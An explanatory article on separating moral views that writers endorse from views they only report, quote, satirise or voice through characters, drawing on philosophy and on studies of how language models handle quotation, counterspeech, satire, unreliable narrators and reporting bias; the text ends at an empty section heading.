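# Separating Endorsed from Described Moral Views in Text Corpora

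## What is the difference between endorsing a moral view and describing one?

Endorsing a moral view means accepting it oneself, while describing one means saying that some person or group accepts it. A writer can describe a view while agreeing with it, disagreeing with it, or having no opinion. For example, an anthropologist who writes that members of a clan consider revenge a duty describes a moral view without endorsing it. Philosophers have long studied this distinction, and it has recently become a practical matter because researchers want to learn what people value from very large amounts of text, which contain many moral views that the writers do not hold.

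A *corpus* is a large collection of text, such as the web pages and books that developers use to train a language model. During training, the model assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a stretch of text, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. Repeating this over trillions of words produces a *base model*, which can continue almost any kind of text in a fitting way. A particular character, such as that of a helpful assistant, comes from later *post-training*. Base model training uses no labels to mark the passages that writers meant sincerely, so whatever the model learns about sincerity comes from the surrounding words.

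### Two senses of "morality"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* distinguishes two senses of the word "morality". In the descriptive sense, a morality is a code of conduct that a society or group puts forward, or that an individual accepts for herself. In the normative sense, morality is the code that all rational people would put forward under certain conditions, and moral theories differ over what those conditions are. The entry uses food as an analogy. Knowing what people regard as food, which includes some things that are neither digestible nor nutritious, does not settle what they would regard as food if they were rational and fully informed.

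An outsider can accept an account of a group's morality, in the descriptive sense, without taking any view about how she herself should behave. But if she accepts an account of morality in the normative sense, she has to regard some conduct as immoral, perhaps including conduct that tempts her. Some philosophers deny that the normative sense refers to anything. Relativists such as Gilbert Harman and Jesse Prinz hold that the only moralities are the actual ones of societies and individuals.

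The same distinction applies to single sentences. "People in this village think it wrong to lend money at interest" is a *descriptive moral claim*, which a visitor could check with a questionnaire. "It is wrong to lend money at interest", said sincerely, is a *normative moral claim*, made in the speaker's own voice. A villager who sincerely says the second sentence makes a normative claim, but her endorsement is a fact about her, and anyone who reports it makes a descriptive claim. A complete and accurate list of everything that the writers in a corpus endorse would therefore still be descriptive morality.

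Endorsement is also different from behaviour. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, the psychologists Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) call what most people do the *descriptive norm* and what most people approve or disapprove of the *injunctive norm*. They suggest that people confuse the two because what is approved is so often what is typical. In their first experiment, they littered the floor of a hospital parking garage at some times and cleared it completely at others, then watched what 139 returning visitors did with handbills left under their windscreen wipers. There were no bins. In the littered garage 41% dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% in the clean one. When an accomplice drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in front of the visitor, the figures were 54% and 6%. Earlier studies had found strong and widespread public disapproval of littering,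 and this was presumably the same whether the floor was littered or clean. Counting the handbills on the floor would therefore have shown how common littering was in that garage, but not whether people approved of it.

The labels are confusing because psychologists and the encyclopedia use "descriptive" differently. Psychologists call a pattern of conduct a "descriptive norm" even if it is not part of anyone's morality. An injunctive norm is a fact about what people approve of, so it belongs to morality in the encyclopedia's descriptive sense.

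Text freely mixes norms about what is permissible with norms about what is common, as Olson and Forbus (2022) saw in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* when they built a program to learn norms from sentences. Their program stores each norm as a record with separate slots for how permissible a behaviour is (obligatory, optional, impermissible, or a combination) and how common it is (from "continuously" down to "never"). "You should not eat on the bus" fills the first slot, and "People never eat on the bus" fills the second. Both slots are needed because a behaviour such as cheating can be quite common even though few people would call it permissible. The program handles plainly worded teachings, in which "should" signals the speaker's evaluation, but the word is a less reliable signal in ordinary prose.

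### Force and content

A moral sentence, like any other, has a *content*, which is what the sentence says, and a *force*, which is what the speaker does with that content, such as asserting it, supposing it, asking about it or joking with it. A writer can assert that stealing is wrong by writing "Stealing is wrong" as its own sentence. The same content appears if she writes "If stealing is wrong, so is buying stolen goods", asks whether stealing is wrong, or writes "The bishop maintained that stealing is wrong", but she doesn't assert it in any of these cases.

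The British philosopher Geach (1965) gave the classic defence of this point in *Assertion*, crediting it to the logician Gottlob Frege. Suppose a father reasons that tormenting the cat is bad, that if doing a thing is bad then getting your little brother to do it is bad, and that getting your little brother to torment the cat is therefore bad. The reasoning is valid only if "bad" means the same thing each time. Yet the father condemns nothing in the "if" sentence, since he is not claiming there that doing a thing is bad. The word therefore keeps its meaning even when the speaker is not using it to condemn. Woods gives a shorter example in *The Frege-Geach Problem*. A speaker can assert "If murder is wrong, it's not profitable" without asserting that murder is wrong.

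A program that searches a corpus for "stealing is wrong" counts every occurrence of those words, whether or not the writer is asserting them. Geach considered whether any word or phrase reliably marks an assertion and found that the obvious candidates fail. A writer can put "it is true that" inside an "if" clause ("If it is true that stealing is wrong ..."), and the verb "is" fails for the same reason. Frege had to invent a special sign for assertion in his logical notation, and ordinary writing has no such sign. Geach thought that readers of nonfiction may instead presume that the author asserts a sentence if it stands alone between full stops and has the grammar of an assertion, though he added that this presumption can fail in various ways. The requirements that the work be nonfiction and that the sentence stand alone both matter for a corpus, which contains a great deal of fiction and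 in which a search result or training passage may begin halfway through a quotation.

Geach also found exceptions in the other direction, where a clause inside a longer sentence keeps its own force. A writer who says that someone "has pointed out that" something is so asserts both that the person maintained it and that it is so. "The fact that" works likewise. A writer who says that someone "is under the illusion that" something is so denies it, and the denial remains even when "if" comes first. "The bishop maintained that stealing is wrong" therefore leaves the writer uncommitted, while "The bishop pointed out that stealing is wrong" commits her to agreeing with him and "The bishop is under the illusion that stealing is wrong" commits her to disagreeing. All three sentences report the bishop's opinion, and a count of the phrase "stealing is wrong" would not distinguish them.

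### Use, mention and inverted commas

Reports often contain the other person's exact words, so a second distinction matters, between using a word and mentioning it. People *use* a word when they say something with it and *mention* it when they talk about the word or quote it. "Lying is common" uses the word "lying", and "'Lying' has five letters" mentions it. Writers usually mark a mention with quotation marks, which combine with the word inside them to refer to that word, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on quotation. People also mention whole claims. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one person calling a vaccine dangerous and another expressing disapproval of somebody for calling vaccines dangerous. Both messages contain the offending words, but the paper calls the second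 kind counterspeech because it repeats a harmful claim to refute it.

A writer can use a moral sentence, rather than just mention it, without asserting it. For example, someone who writes "If stealing is wrong, so is buying stolen goods" uses the words "stealing is wrong" but doesn't assert that stealing is wrong.

Writers do not always put quotation marks around the words they mention, so a simple program that searches for the marks will miss some mentions. Simon Fraser University's *use and mention*, a teaching page, collects examples of missing marks from the popular press and the philosopher John Stuart Mill. *Notes to Quotation* (Cappelen, Lepore and McKeever, 2023) cites the philosopher Paul Saka, who distinguishes use from mention by the speaker's intentions and treats the marks as an optional way of showing those intentions. In his view, a writer can use and mention the same words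 at once. When a reporter writes that the minister called the raid "a disgrace", readers may be unable to tell from the sentence whether the reporter agrees.

A harder case involves no quotation. The Oxford moral philosopher R. M. Hare held that people normally use words like "good" and "ought" to guide action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that, on his account, to assent sincerely to "A ought to do this" is to have an overriding desire that A do it. But Hare noticed that people also say "ought" without any such commitment. Somebody may say "You ought to go and call on the So-and-sos" and mean only that people in general, or people of a certain kind, expect a visit. Hare called this an "inverted commas" use, because the speaker uses the moral word as if it were in quotation marks. Used this way, "good" means roughly "what others call good".

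Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Fact and Representation*, sets out Hare's readings of a sentence like "I ought to do X". It may state a sociological fact, that the generally accepted standard requires X, or a psychological fact, that the speaker has a feeling that he ought to do X. It may also be a value judgement proper. Hare allowed combinations of these, and also recognised ironic uses and a "conventional" use, in which the speaker pays lip service by commending a thing just because everyone else does.

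Hare's test for whether someone has made a value judgement was whether the speaker sees that agreeing with the judgement commits him to a command addressed to himself, "Let me do X". He offered this as a definition because he saw no other way to settle the question. The definition is reasonable, but it refers to something in the speaker's mind, so a reader who has only the sentence cannot apply it. In later work Hare described how an entire setting can cancel a speaker's commitment. His example was the theatre, where by convention nobody subscribes to what they say behind the arch at the front of the stage. He had heard that actors therefore have a rule that anyone who discovers a real fire backstage must shout something other than "Fire!".

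Spielthenner (2005), in *What is a Value Judgement?*, collects more sentences that look like moral or evaluative judgements but may not be. "You should go to church on Sundays" can simply report an obligation. A shop assistant who calls a cheese excellent may be applying the trade's standard without caring for the cheese. A husband who says he should be faithful to his wife, but attaches no importance to faithfulness, makes no value judgement on Spielthenner's account, which requires the speaker to express an attitude of his own. One could equally say that the husband makes a value judgement insincerely, but either way he does not endorse fidelity. Spielthenner also notes that a sentence with no moral word can be a reproach, such as "Mr. X didn't congratulate Ms. Y on her birthday".

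### Six sentences about lying

Each of the invented sentences below contains the words "lying is fine", to make the distinctions easier to see.

| Kind | Sentence | Who endorses what |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere claim | "Lying is fine, and I have never understood the fuss about it." | The writer endorses lying. |
| Report | "Most of the traders I interviewed think lying is fine." | The traders endorse lying, if the report is accurate. The writer's own view is unknown. |
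| Conditional | "If lying is fine, then so is asking your sister to lie for you." | Nobody endorses lying here. The writer accepts only the link between the two claims. |
| Villain's line | "'Lying is fine,' said the Count, and he sealed the forged letter." | A fictional count endorses lying. The novelist's view is unknown. |
| Joke | "Sure, lying is fine. It did wonders for my first marriage." | Nobody endorses lying. The writer very likely thinks the opposite. |
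| Rebuttal | "The idea that lying is fine rarely survives being lied to." | The writer rejects the view. Some unnamed person may hold it. |

A search for the phrase finds it six times, but the writer endorses it only once. No simple filter isolates that one use. Removing text in quotation marks would exclude the Count's line but leave the other five uses. Removing "if" clauses would exclude the conditional, though a person who writes that sentence may well be using the sister example to argue *against* lying. Geach's clue, that a free-standing sentence in nonfiction is probably an assertion, correctly identifies the sincere claim, but the first sentence of the joke is free-standing too. The detail about the marriage shows that it is a joke, but only to a reader who knows something about marriages.

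The report gives secondhand evidence that some people endorse lying, so a researcher studying traders should keep it. It doesn't show whether the person who wrote the sentence endorses lying. Even a perfect reading of all six sentences would miss some people who approve of lying. Someone who writes "I told her the dress looked lovely, and I would do it again" has endorsed at least one lie without using the phrase.

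### Three steps from text to values

A researcher must take three steps to get from a corpus to values that a person or an AI system ought to adopt.

The first step is to infer what the writer endorses from the words on the page. Force, mention, fiction and irony all affect this inference, and a careless tally attributes a character's opinion to the novelist. The evidence lies partly in the sentence, partly in the surrounding text, and partly in facts about the writer and the occasion that may appear nowhere in the corpus.

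The second step is to infer "human values" from the views of many writers. Even if a researcher knew what every writer endorsed, the writers would still disagree, and some have written thousands of pages while most people have published nothing. The researcher therefore needs an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many people's differing views into a single answer. The word "morality" is little help in choosing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that, in its descriptive sense, the word may refer to the code of a society, of a religious group within that society or of one individual, and that a large society may have no single code that its members regard as most important. The entry suggests that all such moralities may share no content beyond a concern with avoiding harm to at least some people.

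The third step goes from the values people hold to the values that ought to be adopted. It needs a *bridging premise*, a claim that links facts about what people value to a conclusion about what to do. The best-known reason for thinking so is Hume's Law, the thesis that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone, but an example can show the need for such a premise without settling whether the thesis is true. Suppose a researcher read every newspaper from a slaveholding society and correctly identified which views each writer endorsed. She would find that many of the writers endorsed slavery, and she would still have to decide how much weight, if any, to give their view.

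## Can a model tell whose moral view a passage expresses?

The first of the three steps from text to values is working out what a writer endorses, which readers do from cues such as the verb "claims", a name beside a line of dialogue, or a detail too absurd to be serious. A language model can use the same cues, and the best models of 2026 use many of them well. When a model gets a passage wrong, it may have missed a cue, and a better model helps with that. The evidence may also lie outside the passage, in an earlier chapter or the name of the publication, and then a longer excerpt helps. Neither will resolve the disagreement over some passages among well-informed readers who have all read the whole book.

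### Quotation and reported speech

Quotation marks, a speaker's name and a reporting verb are the clearest signs that a view belongs to someone other than the writer. The verb may also show whether the writer agrees. These signs are missing when an excerpt begins in the middle of a quotation, and a writer can stop using them partway through a report. Suppose a newspaper prints "The minister called the strike selfish. Nurses have a duty to their patients." The second sentence may continue the minister's argument or give the reporter's own opinion, and the passage doesn't show which.

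In *Zero-Shot Belief*, Murzaku and Rambow (2025) tested models on the related factual question of who presents an event as having happened. They used FactBank, a collection of texts in which annotators recorded how far the writer, and each person the writer cites, presents an event as real. They gave the models no training examples. Open, commercial and reasoning models all struggled, particularly with nested beliefs, which the writer attributes to somebody else.

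Sometimes the mistake lies in the question the researcher gave the model. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, found such a case in an experiment where teams of three AI agents planned trips. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. A separate model checked the agents' messages against six facts and was told to flag any statement incompatible with them. It flagged 29% of the facts when the agents exchanged no messages and 55% when each agent read everything the others wrote. Rodrigues at first took the rise as evidence that the error was spreading through the team, but the checking instruction also caught agents who merely reported the error, such as by writing that the booking record listed Lisbon while the task said Barcelona.

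Rodrigues then had three models from different companies relabel the saved messages, marking each wrong value as something the message asserted or something it attributed to another source. A simple sum links the resulting rates:

*H*<sub>M</sub> = *H*<sub>A</sub> + *H*<sub>T</sub>

With full sharing, the rate at which messages mentioned a wrong value rose by 20 percentage points, while the rate at which they asserted one fell by 2 points, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. Of 50 messages from teammates who had seen the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to another source and one gave the right destination. Nobody has yet checked the labels by hand, and only ten trials used full sharing. Some later trials showed a small rise in asserted errors under a looser way of counting.

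The experiment concerned travel plans, but the same arithmetic applies to moral claims. If a newspaper prints more interviews with people who defend revenge, it will contain more praise of revenge, even if none of its reporters has changed their views.

### Rebuttals

A rebuttal shares words with the statement it rejects. Writers usually signal the rejection by using a phrase such as "the charge that", calling the claim false, or giving evidence against it. But the signal can be faint. In one example from Gligorić and colleagues, somebody complains that schools are force-feeding children Islam. Another person replies by asking what they mean by "being forced fed" and says they have seen nothing like it. A reader who saw only the reply would have trouble telling what it opposes.

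In 2024 Gligorić and colleagues measured how well language models handled such replies. They used 1,826 statements containing hate speech or misinformation, each paired with a reply opposing it. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech, and social media users and recruited volunteers wrote the replies to misinformation. The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words. The researchers had three OpenAI models classify whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it. They also had these models and several purpose-built filters classify whether each text was itself hate speech or misinformation. The correct answers for a reply were "mention" and "not harmful".

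| What GPT-4 did | Hate speech | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Took a reply's mention for a sincere use | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Took a sincere use for a mention | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| Flagged a reply as harmful | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| Flagged a reply as harmful, after instruction in the distinction | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Flagged a harmful original | 80.0% | 92.0% |
| Flagged a harmful original, after instruction in the distinction | 77.6% | 89.6% |

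GPT-4 had the lowest average error of the three models, but it mistook at least a fifth of the replies for sincere statements. GPT-3.5 Turbo made that mistake in 7% to 8% of cases, but it also classed half of the real misinformation as mentions, so it was no better at telling sincere statements from mentions. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for sincere statements, compared with 4.5% of those it had recognised as mentions. Some purpose-built filters were far worse, and one fake-news classifier flagged 98% of the replies to misinformation.

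Particular words seem to have caused some of the errors. GPT-4 flagged 12% of the replies to hate speech against Jewish people but only 1% of the replies to hate speech against women. It did better on misinformation when the reply used strong words of rejection such as "fake" or "lying". It flagged 25% of the replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks and 10% of those that did not, even though quotation marks ought to be the clearest cue. This may be because people tend to quote the harshest language word for word.

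The researchers then gave GPT-4 a definition of use and mention and some worked examples, and told it to reason step by step. They also told it that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful. Wrongful flags fell by 83% for hate speech and 59% for misinformation, though GPT-4 also missed a few more of the harmful originals. Some of the improvement may have come from that last instruction rather than from GPT-4 getting better at telling use from mention.

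These figures are out of date because OpenAI has since replaced all three models. Gligorić and colleagues also did not measure how well people would have done on the same texts. Their design is still useful, in which two texts share their most offensive words but differ in what the writer does with them.

### Satire and irony

A satirist states a view she rejects, usually in the voice of someone who holds it. *WISE* (2025), a study of fake and satirical news, lists absurd scenarios and a sarcastic tone among the signs of satire. Earlier detection programs also relied on slang, negative emotion and punctuation. But readers need to know what normally happens to recognize a scenario as absurd. The surest sign that an article is satire is often the name of the website, which an excerpt may lack. Some satirists, like Jonathan Swift in *A Modest Proposal*, never openly drop the pretence.

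In 1961, the literary critic Wayne Booth distinguished the *narrator*, the voice that tells the story, from the *implied author*, the set of values that the work as a whole conveys. In satire, the narrator's views differ from the implied author's. Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026), in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, tested whether models can describe this difference, using 500 articles from the American site The Onion and 500 from its Australian counterpart, the Betoota Advocate. One article reports that a woman has paused her scrolling to declare that she will read 20 books this year. The narrator treats the declaration as a serious change of habit, but the article as a whole implies that she will go straight back to her phone.

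A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the answers from 1 to 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 5.00 and 4.94 for stating what the implied author believes in 100 Australian articles. Four small open models averaged between 2.5 and 3.9, and they often repeated the invented events as though they had happened. The small models improved in 16 of 17 comparisons when the researchers asked them to set out the narrator's account, the implied author's belief and the gap between them. A prompt with the same steps but no literary terms worked about as well or better, so the gain probably came from splitting up the question.

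Every article in this test was satirical and the models only had to explain the satire, whereas a program reading a corpus must first detect it. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026) reports detection results for sentences that mix languages. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B labelled 62.4% of them correctly without special training and 73.9% after training on examples, while OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 mini labelled 54.1% correctly. These are not frontier models, and a single sentence offers little context, so the results are weak evidence of how well GPT-5.6 would detect satire in a whole article.

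A high score on satire detection can also mislead. Gupta and colleagues note that earlier classifiers learned stylistic shortcuts instead of using the content of the joke. Such a classifier could correctly label an article as satire without identifying the satirist's beliefs.

### Characters and narrators

Programs can now identify the speakers of dialogue in novels well. In *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Attali and Epure (2026) trained a program to match each quotation to a character mentioned nearby. They used more than 35,000 hand-labelled quotations from 22 English novels and tested the program only on novels left out of its training. For characters who appear at least ten times, it identified the right speaker 94.5% of the time. Accuracy was 99.3% when the narrator names the speaker ("Sarrasine cried"), 95.5% when the narrator uses a pronoun or description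 ("she said"), and 89.3% when the narrator gives no speaker, as often happens in a long conversation. Overall accuracy fell to 92.7% when the program had a quarter as much surrounding text.

Readers judge whether a novelist agrees with a speaker by looking at how the narrator describes him, what other characters reply and how his plans turn out. This evidence may be hundreds of pages away from the speech, so an excerpt of a villain's speech may contain a good argument for cruelty and no sign that the novelist rejects it.

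Novelists also report characters' thoughts without quotation marks, which critics call *free indirect discourse*. For example: "Edith folded the letter. Of course she would not tell him. What harm had a small lie ever done between cousins? Tomorrow she would bring flowers." The narrator refers to Edith as "she" and uses the past tense, but the thoughts are Edith's. The cues are "of course", the question she asks herself, and "tomorrow", which counts from her day, not the narrator's. No phrase such as "she thought" marks the change. If the passage had said "A small lie had never done any harm between cousins", and the narrator generally talked the way Edith does, a reader with only that sentence would probably take it for the narrator's opinion. Tests of quotation attribution do not cover this form because it contains no quotation.

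A narrator who tells the story in the first person may be wrong from beginning to end. Booth called a narrator reliable when he speaks or acts in accordance with the implied author's norms, and unreliable when he does not. Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*, turned later versions of this idea into three tests:

- whether the narrator shows verbal signs of unreliability, such as hedging, a defensive tone or an admitted lapse of memory;
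- whether another character contradicts the narrator, or the narrator describes an unreliable past self and seems not to have changed;
- whether the narrator resembles a stock type, namely the naïf who is blind to wrongs, the madman, the cunning rogue or the clown who turns every failure into a success.

Ten people with degrees in English literature labelled 817 short passages from fiction, blogs, Reddit and hotel reviews. Pairs of them agreed well before discussing their answers, with kappa scores of 0.71 to 0.75 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The models did poorly, with best scores, averaged over all the labels, of 64 out of 100 for verbal signs, 36 for contradictions and 31 for stock types. The annotators had worked from the same passages, so the low scores suggest poor comprehension rather than missing evidence.

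The models tested, which included Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, were small or are now old. When Gupta and colleagues used the same four stock types for their satirical articles, the judge model accepted GPT-5.6 Luna's choice 95% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol's 98% of the time. That was a different task with a more lenient standard, because the judge only had to find the choice well justified. Still, a score of 31 from 2025 is poor evidence of what frontier models can do now. The tests also cover more than morals, and a narrator who forgets the date of a wedding may still have sound moral views.

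### Invented facts and invented verdicts

Removing fiction from the corpus would avoid many of these difficulties, but it would also remove evidence, because of a puzzle that philosophers call *imaginative resistance*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* explains that readers accept time travel and talking mice on an author's word, but balk when the author declares that something monstrous was right. David Hume noticed in 1757 that he could enjoy old poems in which princesses fetch water from the spring, but could not share the sentiments of a poet who described vicious conduct without blaming it.

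In a very short example story by the philosopher Brian Weatherson, Jack and Jill stand arguing in the fast lane of a motorway and hold up the traffic. Craig shoots them, and the cars drive on over the bodies. The narrator concludes that Craig did the right thing, because the pair should have argued somewhere else. Readers accept the events but reject the conclusion. Tamar Szabó Gendler described this reaction in 2000 as a "doubling of the narrator". The reader wants to reply "That's what you think", because she now hears the sentence as someone's opinion and not as a truth within the story.

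Philosophers disagree about why readers resist imagining that a moral view they reject is true in a story. Some hold that readers *cannot* imagine it. Kendall Walton argues that whether an act is wrong depends on what the act is like, and that people are unable to imagine this dependence working differently. Gendler argues that readers *will not* imagine it. In her account, people who read realistic fiction import facts into the story and export facts from it. They import the laws of physics into a hospital novel, and they may export what they read there about thyroid disease. When a narrator approves of killing a baby because she is a girl, readers feel that the author wants them to export the approval too, and they refuse.

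Others deny there is anything special to explain. Kathleen Stock argued in 2005 that the baby example merely lacks context, and that readers could make sense of the verdict if every girl in the town faced unspeakable slavery. Critics reply that the story gives no such context, so readers should assume there is none. In experiments, Liao and colleagues found that readers resist the same verdict more in some genres than in others, and Kim, Kneer and Stuart concluded that resistance to moral and non-moral claims alike depends on how weird the claim is.

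If Gendler is even partly right, the moral verdicts in realistic fiction often work as claims about the actual world. Stock names *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, *To Kill a Mockingbird* and *Hard Times* as novels whose authors set out to instil moral beliefs. A researcher who deleted all fiction from a corpus would delete Harriet Beecher Stowe's sincere condemnation of slavery along with the slave traders' speeches in the same novel.

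Other moral content in stories is harder to extract because no sentence states it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Puzzles and Paradoxes of Imagination and the Arts* describes Martha Nussbaum's view that literature develops a reader's ability to see what matters morally in a situation. A novel could do this without stating any moral verdict for a program to extract.

Resistance is still an unreliable guide to what an author endorses. It depends on the reader's own morals, so a reader who already approved of killing girls would notice nothing odd. It also depends on attention. Bradford Skow recalls reading *My Side of the Mountain*, in which a father finds his runaway fourteen-year-old living in a hollow tree, admires his setup and goes home without him. Skow accepted this as a boy's adventure and only later saw it as poor parenting. Sympathy for a character is not proof of endorsement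 either, since the makers of *Breaking Bad* draw the audience to Walter White's side while keeping his crimes in view. A reader who replies "That's what you think" may also be wrong about the author. Weatherson invented the motorway story for a philosophy article and presumably does not want Craig to go free.

### Where informed readers disagree

Some texts leave open whose moral view they express, so there is no single right answer. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) cites literary theories that treat this openness as part of a work's value. Roman Ingarden wrote of "spots of indeterminacy" that each reader must fill in, and Umberto Eco wrote of the "open work" that allows more than one interpretation.

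Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, measured how much readers differ over a story's moral. They point out that one reader of Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper may learn that hard work pays off, and another that those with resources should share them. They translated plot summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries into 14 languages, asked three people per version to write down the moral, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with a maximum of 1. Answers from two readers of the same story scored 0.42 on average when they had read it in different languages and only about 0.01 higher when they had read it in the same language, so most of the disagreement was between individuals rather than language groups.

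Wu and Piper gave the same task to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old models. The models' morals were closer to individual readers' answers than those answers were to one another, and in a separate survey readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to human-written ones. But the models' answers varied much less across languages than the readers' did. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 answers. The models apparently gave answers near the middle of the range of human readings, which are agreeable but hide how much those readings vary. The evidence comes from summaries, which simplify a novel before anyone interprets it, and the readers stated the lesson they themselves drew, which need not be the author's.

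Disagreement among annotators affects how researchers should mark a model's answers. The annotators for Brei and colleagues sometimes needed 15 to 20 minutes to choose a label for a complicated narrator, and a third person decided if they could not agree. The final answer key does not distinguish those passages from the easy ones. Gupta and colleagues had three people score a small model's statements of what the satirist believed. The three scorers, who also wrote the paper, agreed only moderately, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A model that disagrees with the key on a disputed passage may have read it as well as the experts did. Researchers could keep every annotator's original label and check whether the model is uncertain about the passages where annotators disagreed.

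### Values without owners

Many programs that detect moral values in text do not identify whose values they are. Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand Morality?*, used a version of GPT-3 to label Reddit comments with the values "the text" reflects, chosen from pairs such as care and harm or loyalty and betrayal. A commenter who appeals to loyalty and a commenter who quotes that appeal to mock it could both receive the label "loyalty". Such labels may be adequate for finding which moral subjects people discuss, but they do not record which values each person accepts.

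Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations*, trained language models to list the views in a paragraph and mark each one as the author's or as that of someone else in the text. Judges could not tell the models' lists from people's lists better than chance. Even so, the researchers warn that the extracted values "should not be attributed to the authors" and that users should treat them only as plausible implications of the text. They also warn against using the method to make moral judgements about individuals. One limitation they give is that the models see only one paragraph at a time, without the rest of the article or novel.

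In one of their examples, interviewers asked mothers in India why a woman might feed her newborn colostrum, the first milk the breast produces, and why she might choose cow's milk instead. From the answers about cow's milk, the program extracted the view that colostrum is dirty. A mother who gave that answer may have believed it herself or may have been explaining what her neighbours believe.

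## Why does the frequency of a moral view in text not measure its support?

The number of sincere statements of a moral view in a corpus is a misleading measure of its support, because people leave most of what they believe unwritten and some people write far more than others. This would be true even if a program could match every moral claim to the person who holds it, and never mistook a joke, a quotation or a villain's speech for the writer's own opinion.

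### What people leave unsaid

*Reporting bias* is the gap between how often people write about something and how common it is in the world. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) warned about it because many programs of the time collected general knowledge from text and treated frequent claims as probably true. They looked up words and phrases in Google's counts from about a trillion words of web text, dating from around 2006.

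| Word or phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| spoke | 11,577,917 |
| laughed | 3,904,519 |
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

Taken at face value, these figures would mean that people murder almost four times as often as they breathe. The web text also mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

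Gordon and Van Durme give two causes. First, people omit what their readers already know. This follows the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that a speaker should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. For example, people mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two. Second, people write about what interests them. A report on a forest fire covers the homes and the people but usually not the chipmunks. The two causes can have opposite effects. People sometimes mention that a man has brown hair, even though this is unsurprising, because they care what other people look like.

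The paper does not discuss morality, but both causes ought to apply to moral views too. People generally have little reason to state a norm that nobody disputes and hardly anybody breaks. Everyone in an office may agree that it is wrong to push a colleague down the stairs without ever writing an email about it, yet the same people may write forty emails about whether it is wrong to microwave fish. A program that counted moral statements in those emails would miss the view they all share.

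People still repeat some of the most obvious moral rules because they care about morality. Parents tell children not to hit, and legal codes prohibit murder. How often a norm appears therefore depends on genre as well as on how many people accept it. There seem to be no direct measurements of how rarely people state undisputed norms, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Do language models correct the bias?

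A language model does more than count phrases, so it might capture what writers leave unsaid. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested this by repeating Gordon and Van Durme's comparisons on three models of the time, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used published statistics to estimate how often people do things such as blink, eat, marry and die, then compared those rates with the models' scores for the same verbs using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 2.94 for raw web counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for BERT and GPT-2, so all three models were further from the estimated rates than the raw counts were.

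The models had learned some unstated facts, and their estimates for blinking and eating were better than the web counts. But they exaggerated the frequency of rare events even more than the web does. BERT ranked "killed" as the most likely verb to complete "The person is ...". Shwartz and Choi suspect that BERT overestimated dying because it had trained on Wikipedia, where many articles are about dead people.

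Larger models did better on at least one kind of fact. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested models on the typical colours of 521 objects. In Google's collection of books, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana" because a writer has little reason to mention that a banana is yellow. Choosing the colour that most often precedes the object's name gave the right answer 36.3% of the time, and RoBERTa was right 37.6% of the time. Google's PaLM, a far larger model, reached 64.9% when given five examples. On objects with a single typical colour, such as carrots, PaLM scored 80.8%, compared with 43.9% for choosing the most frequent colour. Liu and colleagues caution that PaLM may have learned these colours from longer passages, which their counts of two- and three-word phrases missed.

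PaLM is an old model, and current ones presumably give the right colour for a banana. But increasing size has not removed every form of the bias. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that learn from images and their captions. Captions seldom mention what is absent from a picture, or what happened before and after it. Enlarging one family of open models and its training data hardly improved the models' handling of negation. People scored 100% on questions about where objects were and on negation, while OpenAI's o1, which is also no longer current, scored 97.6% and 64.7%, respectively.

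Colours are also easier to learn from text than the level of support for a moral view. A model can learn that bananas are yellow from many indirect clues that all point to the same fact. Support for a moral view is a fact about a whole population, including people who write nothing, but most of the clues come from people who do write. The best clue is probably a published opinion poll. A model trained on the poll may report the right figure, but that figure comes from the pollsters' count.

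Recent models' survey answers suggest that reporting bias is not the only distortion. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 18 models' answers to survey questions with people's. The models leaned moderately towards kinder and more socially desirable answers. This lean was stronger in larger models and weaker, but still present, when models used step-by-step reasoning. A model that simply exaggerated the murders and scandals in its training text would probably not err in this direction, so post-training may be partly responsible.

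### An invented example with 1,000 people

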